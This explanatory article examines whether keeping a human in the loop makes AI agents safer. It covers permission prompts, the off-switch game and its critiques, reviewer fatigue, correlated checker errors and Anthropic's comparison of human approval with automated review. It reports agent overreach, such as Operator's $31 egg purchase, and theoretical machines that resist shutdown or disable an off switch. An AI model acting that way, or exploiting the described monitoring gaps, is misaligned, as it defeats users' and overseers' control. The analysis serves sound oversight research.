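# Does keeping a human in the loop make AI systems safer and more controllable?

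## What it means to keep a human in the loop, and what is claimed for it

Keeping a human in the loop means having an automated system wait for a person's decision before it acts. Discussion of it now centres on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. A chatbot's error has no effect until somebody relies on it, but an agent may have already sent an email or spent money by the time anyone notices a mistake. Many developers, researchers and lawmakers therefore hold that an agent is safer when a person can approve, steer or stop what it does. This person, called the overseer, is responsible for noticing and stopping wrong or harmful actions. In consumer products, the overseer is usually the user, who also has other things to do.

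Agents are also working alone for longer. Anthropic found this trend in its coding agent, Claude Code, when it analysed millions of interactions with its Claude models for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

### Where a person can enter

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as running in a cycle in which it plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Each result shapes the next step, so nobody can list in advance everything the agent will do.

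*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, includes an example of where a person fits into this cycle. In this hypothetical example, an employee asks the prototype to book a seat on the next day's shuttle to work.

Before the agent starts, the employee can set limits. Magentic-UI lets users list the websites the agent may open, and the agent needs explicit approval to open any others, so the employee could confine it to the shuttle company's site. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI's cloud browser for ChatGPT, a current consumer product, has a similar setting with three levels. "Always ask", the default, prompts the user at every new site. "Auto approve" lets ChatGPT check the address and stop only if something looks unsafe, and "Always allow" opens every site, which OpenAI advises against. Such limits keep working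 when nobody is paying attention. But they only restrict which sites the agent opens, not what it does there, so OpenAI's browser still asks the user to confirm each booking and payment.

Magentic-UI next drafts a plan as a list of plain sentences, and the employee corrects the booking link, clarifies the pick-up spot and presses a button to accept. A run can take anywhere from minutes to hours, so a misunderstanding is much easier to fix before it starts than afterwards. The user may also know something useful. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of a laptop charger that only the manufacturer's own site officially sells, when the agent might reasonably have planned to search Amazon. A plan only covers what the agent expects to find, so if the shuttle is full, the agent needs a new plan, and Magentic-UI goes back to the user for approval.

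The agent stops at the payment page, and the employee enters the card details and approves the booking. This is a permission prompt, a request that a person allow or deny one action before the agent carries it out. Permission prompts exist largely to prevent overreach, where an agent goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. Operator, an early OpenAI web agent, overreached when it spent $31 on a dozen eggs. AARP, the American organisation for older people, wrote that it "went rogue".

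Deciding which actions should require a person's approval is hard. Magentic-UI sorts actions by whether the user can undo them. Uploading a file always triggers a prompt and scrolling a page never does. Clicking a button may or may not be reversible, so a language model decides whether to put a human in the loop. Clicks that it lets through have had only automated review, in which a second model rather than a person decides whether an agent's action may run. Asking about every action would produce dozens of prompts in a task with dozens of actions, and Anthropic says that users sometimes stop paying attention to them. This decline in attention as the number of prompts grows is called approval fatigue.

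Between prompts, the employee can watch the live browser and interrupt. In the shuttle example, the employee dislikes the seat, takes over the browser, picks another and hands control back. The agent doesn't wait for the employee, so one who is away gets whichever seat it chose. OpenAI's earlier product required the user's supervision on certain sites, through what the help page *ChatGPT agent* calls "watch mode". Interrupting also depends on working software. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes occasions when the agent asked the user to take over but a frozen interface made that impossible.

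Last, the employee checks the result by tracing what the agent did and confirming that it booked the right shuttle. Because the shuttle is already paid for, this check cannot stop the purchase, though it can lead to a cancellation if the company allows one.

All of these chances to edit, pause or refuse help only if the user recognises that there is a problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of museum tickets, where the user has to notice that the agent has picked the wrong day, or that the museum is closed on the right one.

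### In the loop, on the loop, fully autonomous

The standard vocabulary comes from the debate on robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on "killer robots", distinguished weapons that use force only on a human command, weapons that a human operator oversees and can override, and weapons that need no human input. The distinction applies to AI agents with little change. An agent with a human in the loop waits for a person's decision before it acts. An agent with a human on the loop acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A fully autonomous agent acts without a person making the decisions or supervising.

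These labels fit single actions better than whole products. The shuttle agent has a human in the loop at the payment page and a human on the loop while it chooses a seat. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, describes an even looser mixture in its entry on *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI's now retired agent. The user could take control and the agent could ask for feedback, but in some cases it went ahead if no feedback came. In those cases, a user who had left the desk would have been out of the loop without knowing it. Human Rights Watch had earlier anticipated a similar problem with weapons, and counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision of it was too limited to matter.

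Official definitions can be broader. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons has a "semi-autonomous" category, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates with a human in the loop. The category includes certain "fire and forget" missiles, which operate on their own after a person has picked the target. By that definition, an employee who approves an AI agent's plan and then leaves it to run unsupervised is still in the loop. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean manual control. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) lists as a myth the belief that the US requires a human in the loop.

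*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to aviation, the weapons debate and machine learning. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. In the weapons debate, the human authorises grave actions. In machine learning, people supply labels, ratings and corrections from which a model learns. An employee who presses "approve" on the shuttle payment could be doing all three jobs with one click, since developers can use such responses as training data. Authorising the payment requires only the authority to spend the money, but preventing harm and teaching the model require someone who has actually looked at the request.

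"Fully autonomous" also has a competing definition. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model has no influence on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, it determines which branch the program takes, then which functions run and with what inputs, then whether the program continues. The paper uses "fully autonomous" only for the highest level, where the model writes and executes new code beyond predefined constraints.

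Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, instead rank agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They treat autonomy as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capabilities, and show this by giving one agent the same research request at each level. An operator does the planning while the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits the plan, divides up the work and can take over at any time. A consultant can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take control. The two rankings can place the same system at different levels. A coding agent that writes new programs but asks before running each one is near the top of the first ranking and well down the second. The second is more useful for questions about oversight because it is based on what the person can do.

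### Four claims under one phrase

People who recommend a human in the loop often promise several things at once. An executive at the marketing firm Intuit Mailchimp told Axios in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) that the practice ensures decisions that "align with human judgment, ethics, and goals". Anthropic is more careful, and lists keeping humans in control and aligning with human values as separate principles. There are at least four distinct claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

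One claim is that keeping a human in the loop makes the system more controllable, meaning that a person's intervention takes effect. Testers can measure this without waiting for an accident. They can order the agent to stop and time how long it keeps going, or change the instructions halfway and count how often it follows the new ones. Steerability means how readily a person can change what a system is doing, before or during a task. An agent with a stop button that always works does very well on such tests, even if nobody ever presses the button in actual use.

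Whether the arrangement causes less harm is a separate question. Testing it requires running the same agent on the same tasks with and without the person, and counting the harmful actions that go through, weighted by how bad they are. Serious harm is rare in ordinary use, so researchers often insert harmful actions or errors on purpose, called seeded failures, to see whether the reviewer catches them. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions shown to the reviewer that the reviewer blocks. A reviewer who blocks 15 out of 20 has a catch rate of 75%. This figure can mislead on its own, because a reviewer who refuses everything scores 100%. A fair test therefore also counts false blocks, which are refusals of actions that were harmless and wanted.

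Fit with human values includes many things unrelated to harm, such as the employee's preference for another seat. The natural way to measure it is to show people everything the agent did and ask whether they endorse it, again comparing runs with and without a person steering. The timing of the question matters, though. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched twelve employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI and found that the participants' idea of a correct result often changed during the task. An agent could therefore satisfy the original request and still miss what the user had come to want. An agent that follows its user perfectly will also follow a user who wants to cheat somebody, so the measure should include whether the other people affected endorse what the agent did.

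The remaining claim is that keeping a human in the loop allows someone to be held responsible. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* argues that if a fully autonomous weapon killed unlawfully, it would be difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, and the robot could not be punished. The law would then fail to deter such killings or give the victims justice. If a human decides before the strike, there is at least someone who might be held responsible. To test this claim, an investigator would take past incidents and establish who approved what, whether that person had the information, time and authority to refuse, and whether the victims obtained any redress. *Losing Humanity* also cites a US Army lawyer, Jeffrey Thurnher, who supported autonomous weapons with a human override but warned that an operator who was "merely a rubber stamp"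 would not provide effective oversight.

Human approval can provide some of these four benefits without the others. Suppose the agent books the shuttle for Thursday instead of Wednesday and the employee approves the payment without reading the date. The system was controllable, since a refusal would have stopped it, and there is a person to blame. But the check prevented no harm, and the result is not what the employee wanted. A spending cap built into the software, by contrast, limits the damage even though nobody approves anything.

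### Supporters and doubters

In a 2025 paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and two other researchers at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, make the broadest case for human control of agents. They collected statements about agents from product material, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the promised benefits and risks under fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They then examined how each value was affected as autonomy increased. Risks to safety, privacy and security grew with every increase, but so did some benefits, especially assistance to users and efficiency. At the highest level of autonomy, they saw "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms, so they recommend semi-autonomous systems with reliable overrides and a person able to say "no".

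One of their reasons is that steps that look safe individually can combine to cause harm. Another is that an agent operating a computer as its user would can delete files or charge a stored credit card without setting off any alarm. They also cite a 1980 incident in which, by their account, American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way, and only people comparing different warning systems exposed the error.

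Mitchell and colleagues classified risks by reasoning about them and did not compare how much harm agents do with and without an overseer. Their ladder is also awkward support for human approval in particular, because a system moves down it when developers restrict in advance what the model can run, which may involve no approver. The people in the missile story could consult a second set of instruments, which put them in a stronger position than an overseer who sees only the agent's own account of its work.

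Mozannar and colleagues also favour human involvement, which they expect to remain essential even as agents improve, to preserve human agency and settle unforeseen ambiguities. But they concede that the record of people working with AI is mixed. Randomised trials found that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot raised productivity, while many other studies found that people and AI together did worse than one of them alone, because the people relied on the AI too much or too little. Over-reliance often takes the form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

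Others doubt the premise that the person is the better judge. Axios notes that this isn't always true, and cites Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at UCLA and a vice president at Amazon Web Services, who says people are used to trusting humans, though not all humans deserve it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think the usual display of an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". Mitchell has also grown more sceptical of the way developers now build oversight, and her 2026 paper with Ghosh and Passi argues that current agent designs weaken the abilities an overseer needs.

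Advocates of full autonomy say that machines could offset human error and irrationality. In some settings there is also no time to involve a person. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Brookings audience in 2024 that he had never heard anyone argue that AI should decide on a nuclear launch, or that it should not intercept incoming missiles when speed is essential. He asked where to draw the line in the cases in between, such as a plane apparently on its way to bomb South Korea, but did not offer an answer.

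## Why a human check should reduce harm, and what the argument assumes

In Altman's in-between cases, deciding whether to ask a person means weighing the chance that the action will help or do damage, how well the person can tell which, and the time it takes to ask. A thought experiment about a robot with an off switch shows how these considerations fit together, and several later papers build on it or criticize it.

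### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to show how a machine could have a reason to let people turn it off. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. They illustrate this with a line from their co-author Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Their solution was to leave the machine unsure of what people want and have it treat a person's decision as evidence of what that is.

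In the game, a robot is considering a single action worth some amount u to a human. Only the human knows u. The robot's only aim is to get the human as much value as possible. It can act without asking, which yields u, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it, which yields u, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

Acting yields E[u] on average, the mean of u's possible values weighted by their probabilities. Stopping yields 0. A human who judges correctly allows the action when u is positive and stops it when u is negative, so deferring yields E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, deferring is never worse on average than acting or stopping. It is strictly better than both whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

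Suppose an agent is about to cancel a subscription that its user seems to have forgotten. There is a 0.9 probability that the user doesn't need it and cancelling saves $10, and a 0.1 probability that the user does need it and cancelling causes $50 of trouble. Cancelling without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or $4 on average. If the agent asks first, a user who always judges correctly approves only the good cancellations, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10, or $9 on average. The extra $5 is the average damage that the user's refusals prevent. A more confident agent still gains by asking, but less. If only one cancellation in a thousand is a mistake, the average gain is five cents.

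Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. But the human's answer has to contain information. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would do no better on average by deferring to her than by choosing the better of acting and stopping.

The original paper used this reasoning to study the machine's incentives. A developer can use the same arithmetic to estimate the value of a permission prompt, whatever the agent's incentives are. If the software enforces the pause, as Magentic-UI does before every file upload, the agent's incentives don't affect whether it waits. They matter more when a model decides for itself whether an action needs approval.

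### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. Adult overseers make mistakes too, and accounting for those mistakes changes the estimated benefit of a human check.

In the subscription example, let c be the user's catch rate, f the rate of false blocks among harmless cancellations, and k the cost of asking, in dollars of the user's time and attention. The user now approves a share 1 − f of the good cancellations and lets through a share 1 − c of the bad ones. Asking is worth 9(1 − f) − 5(1 − c) − k, which simplifies to 4 + 5c − 9f − k. Acting is worth 4, so asking is better only if

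5c > 9f + k.

Here is what asking would be worth with five hypothetical users, if each prompt costs 50 cents of attention:

| User | Catch rate | False-block rate | Average value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 5% | $7.05 |
| Distracted | 10% | 2% | $3.82 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | $3.50 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | $1.50 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | −$0.50 |

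Asking is worth more than the $4 from acting unchecked only if the user is careful. The coin-flipper catches five times as many bad cancellations as the distracted user, but asking the coin-flipper is worth less because they also refuse so many good ones. Even if asking were free, it would be worthwhile only if the user were at least 1.8 times as likely to refuse a bad cancellation as a good one.

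For any action, let p be the probability that it is harmful, L the average loss if it is, and G the average gain if it isn't. Asking beats acting when

p × L × c > (1 − p) × G × f + k.

The left side is the damage the person prevents, and the right side is the value lost when the person blocks good actions, plus the burden of asking. If an action would do more harm than good on average, it is better to compare asking with not acting at all. Asking is then worthwhile only if (1 − p) × G × (1 − f) is greater than p × L × (1 − c) + k, that is, if the value of the good actions the person lets through exceeds the harm from the bad ones plus the burden of the prompts.

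Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, showed that this approach works for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. If we ignore the burden of asking, the decision depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, illustrates the burden of asking with an imagined household robot that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. Such a robot would do nothing unwanted but would be practically useless.

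The general condition helps explain why developers reserve approval prompts for actions that a user can't undo. If one action in a thousand is harmful and the loss is $50, even a perfect reviewer prevents only five cents of damage per prompt on average. If the loss is $50,000, a reviewer who catches just 10% of harmful actions prevents $5 per prompt.

A check can fail this test and still reduce harm. If nothing else changes, any catch rate above zero reduces harm compared with letting the agent act unchecked, but the reduction may be too small to justify the check. Someone who cared only about preventing harm by the agent would not run it at all.

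How much human error is too much depends on how confident the system is. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that thinks a hotel booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who never errs is worth 40.5. Asking adds so little that the assistant does better to book without it if the user's answers are wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. A misheard "no" would count as a wrong answer.

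Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also allowed for error, but of a forgiving kind. Their human is close to guessing when little depends on the answer and very reliable when a lot does. If the robot's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring is

σ² × s − |μ| × q,

where s is how steeply, on average, the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and q is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The term |μ| × q is what random interruptions would cost, and σ² × s is the value of the information in the human's answer. An overseer who clicks "approve" without reading has an s of zero, even when the stakes are enormous. That is a different kind of error from the one in their model, and a more worrying one for permission prompts.

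### Should a system obey a mistaken order?

If people make mistakes, a system might do better by working out what they really want than by following every order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at every step and can either follow it or do what it infers the human would prefer. They proved that if the human sometimes gives a poor order, a robot with an accurate model of her can do better than one that always obeys. They write that a self-driving car should give up control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

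Simulations raise a real objection to treating human approval as final. As a simulated robot learned, it obeyed less and less until it followed only correct orders, and its owner was better off.

But the proof requires the robot's model of the human to be accurate. When Milli and colleagues removed some of the things the human cared about from the model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than one that always obeyed. The paper also proposes a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether each makes sense under its model. If many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow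 orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

That advice seems right for current agents. A system that badly misunderstands its user will tend to interpret the user's objections as mistakes, just when the user most needs to be able to stop it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), an early reply to the off-switch game, starts from a similar concern, that the first version of an advanced system may contain errors and people should therefore be able to redirect it even if its code is faulty.

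Neth adds that listening to people is different from deferring to them. If the user's answers are wrong 2% of the time, the assistant in the hotel example has no reason to avoid hearing her answer, but it will make the booking whatever she says. Neth also considers a higher-stakes example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the system were confident enough in the plan and suspected that people might misreport their wishes, it could go ahead without asking, and nobody could reverse the result.

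The off-switch result also depends on the game lasting a single round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* extends it to 100 rounds with two possible actions. If the human rejects the first action and tells the robot to shut down, the robot does better to sit idle for a round and then propose the other action. The essay fixes this by giving the human a third answer, "wait", so that an order to shut down no longer also serves to reject a single proposal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. With another source, a robot might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide alone. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes from this that deference depends on what else the system can find out, as well as on how well it judges its own uncertainty.

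### When the person and the system know different things

The original game assumes that the human knows exactly what the action is worth. Users of real agents often don't know this, because the agent has read files and web pages that they haven't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a version in which each side has only part of the information.

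In one of their examples, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or new version of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations of code and system are equally likely. Running old code on the old system has a payoff of 3, and running new code on the new system has a payoff of 5. New code crashes the old system, for a payoff of −5, while old code fails on the new system without doing damage, for a payoff of −1.

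If the assistant always asks, a user with the old system should refuse, because approving would lose 1 on average. A user with the new system should approve and gain 2 on average. Always asking is therefore worth 1. The assistant can raise this to 7/4 by running old code immediately and asking only about new code. In this example, asking every time is a mistake even though the user is perfectly rational and asking carries no penalty.

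The problem is that the prompt omits which version the code is for. If the prompt included this, the user would approve exactly the two good combinations, and always asking would be worth 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. But if the human gets more information without getting all of it, the best assistant doesn't always defer more, and sometimes defers less.

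### Letting the agent choose when to ask

Asking a human about everything is burdensome, so an agent needs a way to choose when to ask. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model this choice as a game with many steps. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. A correction or shutdown is possible only when the agent asks and the human oversees, so nobody can override the agent if it chooses to act. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forcing an intervention would be impractical or impossible.

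Their main theorem is that if an agent switches from asking to acting at some point and is no worse off for it, the human is no worse off either. The theorem assumes that the game is a "Markov potential game", meaning that when either player changes its behaviour, its own gain equals the rise in a single shared function. It also assumes that the part of the human's payoff outside the shared function doesn't rise when the agent asks more often. When the agent switches to acting, its gain therefore equals the rise in the shared function. The human gets the same rise, and the other part of their payoff doesn't fall.

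The simplest way to meet both assumptions is to give the agent and the human identical rewards. The theorem is then almost trivial, because whatever helps one helps the other by definition. Much of the difficulty of making AI systems safe lies in giving the agent the same rewards as the human.

Overman and Bayati also prove two results for the case where the human and the AI have identical rewards, which penalise unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. First, if any completely safe way of working together exists, one such way uses the least oversight, and neither side can save effort by departing from it alone without giving up safety. Second, if each correction reduces task performance by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99, the total loss is at most 100ε.

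These results require somebody to specify which actions are unsafe in each situation. A developer with a complete list could often block those actions in software without asking anyone. Overman and Bayati present the theorems as a specification for designers, and they are more useful for that than as evidence that human checks work.

They also ran two tests. In the first, they added lava to a simple grid world after an agent had learned its route. The simulated human knew only how to avoid the lava, not where the goal was, and corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random. With training, the rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero. The second test used 144 scenarios in which an assistant receives incomplete instructions, such as being asked to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without being told the amount. After training, the assistant asked at 99.4% of risky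 steps and 3.9% of safe ones.

But the "human" overseer in the second test was also a language model. The agent learned when to ask, but the rules made every risky step safe as long as it asked and the overseer looked, so the overseer's catch rate was 100% by design.

### What has to go right for a check to stop harm

The share of harmful actions that a human check stops is the product of three numbers:

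share shown to the person × catch rate × share still stoppable.

The catch rate here applies to the actions the person sees, and the share still stoppable applies to those the person catches.

If some of an agent's harmful actions bypass the approval step, the person checking its actions won't see them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) presents an open-source approval system for coding agents, which Turan notes works only because the agent is configured to ask for approval. To rule out a bypass, developers would have to run the agent without direct access to files or the network, so that every action went through the check. Even then, a person who approves each step separately might miss a harmful combination, such as reading a password, writing it to a file and publishing the file.

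A human in the loop can usually still stop a larger share of harmful actions than a human on the loop, who might notice a bad email only after it has been sent. But an approval prompt can also come too late if an unreviewed earlier step has already done the damage.

If a check shows a person 60% of harmful actions and the person catches 80% of those, it stops 48% of all harmful actions, provided the caught ones can still be stopped. If a quarter of the caught actions have already taken effect, it stops 36%. A check that shows the person everything stops only 10% if the person catches 10%, even though it sounds stricter. In the first example, raising the share shown from 60% to 100% would help only if the catch rate stayed above 48%. Developers directly control how much the person sees, and may be tempted to treat that as the measure of safety.

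### A reviewer who tires

Turan's paper models what happens if people get worse at catching problems as they review more actions. It uses 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score, and every action above a chosen threshold goes to a reviewer. The reviewer is perfectly reliable until the number of reviews exceeds a set capacity. Reliability then drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would reach 20% at the 65th review.

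Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions that should go to the reviewer:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Showing the reviewer everything was worse in all three cases. Without fatigue, the best policy on the same data was to send almost everything to the reviewer, because Turan had counted letting through an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as an unnecessary prompt. Fatigue would also help an attacker who hid one malicious request among many harmless ones.

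Turan says plainly that this is a model, not a human study. He assumed that reviewers tire, and his finding that more review can reduce safety follows from that assumption. The percentages deserve even less weight, because the modelled reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, never blocks a harmless action and doesn't recover with rest. About two-thirds of the 125 actions count as dangerous, presumably far more than in ordinary work. Experiments are needed to measure how quickly real people tire and how many harmful actions they catch when fresh.

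Turan also had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. If human reviewers disagree as much, one may count a block as a catch when another would call it a false block, so a catch rate means little unless the researchers say who decided which actions were harmful.

### When two checkers make the same mistakes

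One possible remedy for a low catch rate is a second checker, such as an automated review before the human one. If two checkers each miss 20% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same actions, 20% still get through, and the second checker adds only cost and false blocks. In general, if each checker misses a share m of harmful actions and their misses have a correlation r, the share that gets past both is m² + r × m × (1 − m).

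A second checker has a harder job because the first has already removed the errors that are easy to catch. Consider 1,000 of the subscription cancellations, 100 of them bad. A first checker who catches 80% of the bad ones and blocks no good ones leaves 20 bad cancellations among 920. To be worth having, the second checker must be at least 9 times as likely to refuse a bad cancellation as a good one, up from 1.8 times for a reviewer with no earlier check. The catch rate that matters is also the second checker's rate on the 20 that the first missed, which may be much lower than their usual rate.

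Language models now do much of this checking, and their mistakes overlap. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had 15 models judge the same claims and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. If two checkers each missed 20% of harmful actions, that correlation would mean 8% got past both, twice as many as if their errors were independent. The overlap may be larger when one model judges another's work. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models from different companies on 568 questions. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

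Better models don't seem to solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap in errors among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture.

Choosing different kinds of checkers helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models and found that groups selected for producing their outputs in different ways agreed on a wrong answer less often than equally capable groups. But some cases are hard for every model. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested three copies of the same model on reading a teammate's situation in a card game. For Claude models, all three copies were wrong together 4.7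 to 18.6 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. Most of the excess came from the difficulty of the cases, and using different models would not remove that part.

A human may be useful as the second checker because people may fail on different actions from models. Most of this evidence compares models with one another, so it doesn't show how much people's mistakes differ from models' mistakes. A difference is most plausible when the person knows something the agent doesn't, such as that the "forgotten" subscription pays for the family's photo backups. It is least plausible when the person has only the agent's own explanation of why the subscription is safe to cancel, because the person will then repeat any mistake in that explanation.

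## Experiments that compare human approval with other arrangements

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) relies heavily on an experiment in which 1,053 people and a model checked the same dangerous commands. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had by default asked users before running commands or changing files. From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in "auto mode", which replaces the user's approval with automated review. By November, Anthropic had extended that default to every plan.

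### One dangerous command among the prompts

The 1,053 were professional testers whom Anthropic hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered Claude Code's permission prompts as they came up. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each tester's session, the vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command caused no damage.

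The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). With that many testers, chance would move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way.

Anthropic also reports that 800 of the commands were blocked by automated review but approved by the tester, and that only 6 went the other way. The other cells follow by subtraction:

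| | Automated review blocked it | Automated review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the automated review could stop a command alone, the two together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the automated review by itself.

The testers were also less likely to catch the commands that automated review had missed, which is where a second checker was most needed. They caught only 6 of those 116 commands, or 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that automated review had blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the model's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Six is a small number, but the shortfall is larger than chance would usually produce.

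The result depends heavily on who makes the final decision. If automated review only flagged commands and a person then decided, the two together would stop only the 137 commands that both refused, or 13%, and the person would approve most of the commands that the model had flagged. This assumes that testers would give the same answers to a prompt that a model had already flagged. They would probably take more care with a rare prompt that came with a warning, but the experiment doesn't show how much more.

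Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI model's rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue and supports the assumption in Turan's model that reviewers tire. But Turan's model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, and these testers missed about five in six dangerous commands from the start, so shorter sessions would still have let most of them through. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous command appeared.

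### How the automated review works

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because users can inspect those edits later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewing model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action, reasoning step by step, and that second decision is final.

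When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewing model receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary because it could lead the reviewing model to approve a bad command, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. Removing the commentary also reduces the risk that the reviewing model will repeat a mistake in the agent's explanation. Anthropic removes the contents of files and web pages too, because an attacker might have planted instructions there. The drawback is that the reviewing model sometimes lacks the information to determine where the agent got a detail, such as the name of the job the agent is about to cancel.

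In March 2026, Anthropic measured the system's error rates on three sets of actions. The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17% figure is the most relevant of the three but also the least certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The quick first judgement alone would have missed 6.6% of the overreach, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions.

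In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Such requests are much harder to judge than an obviously destructive command. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

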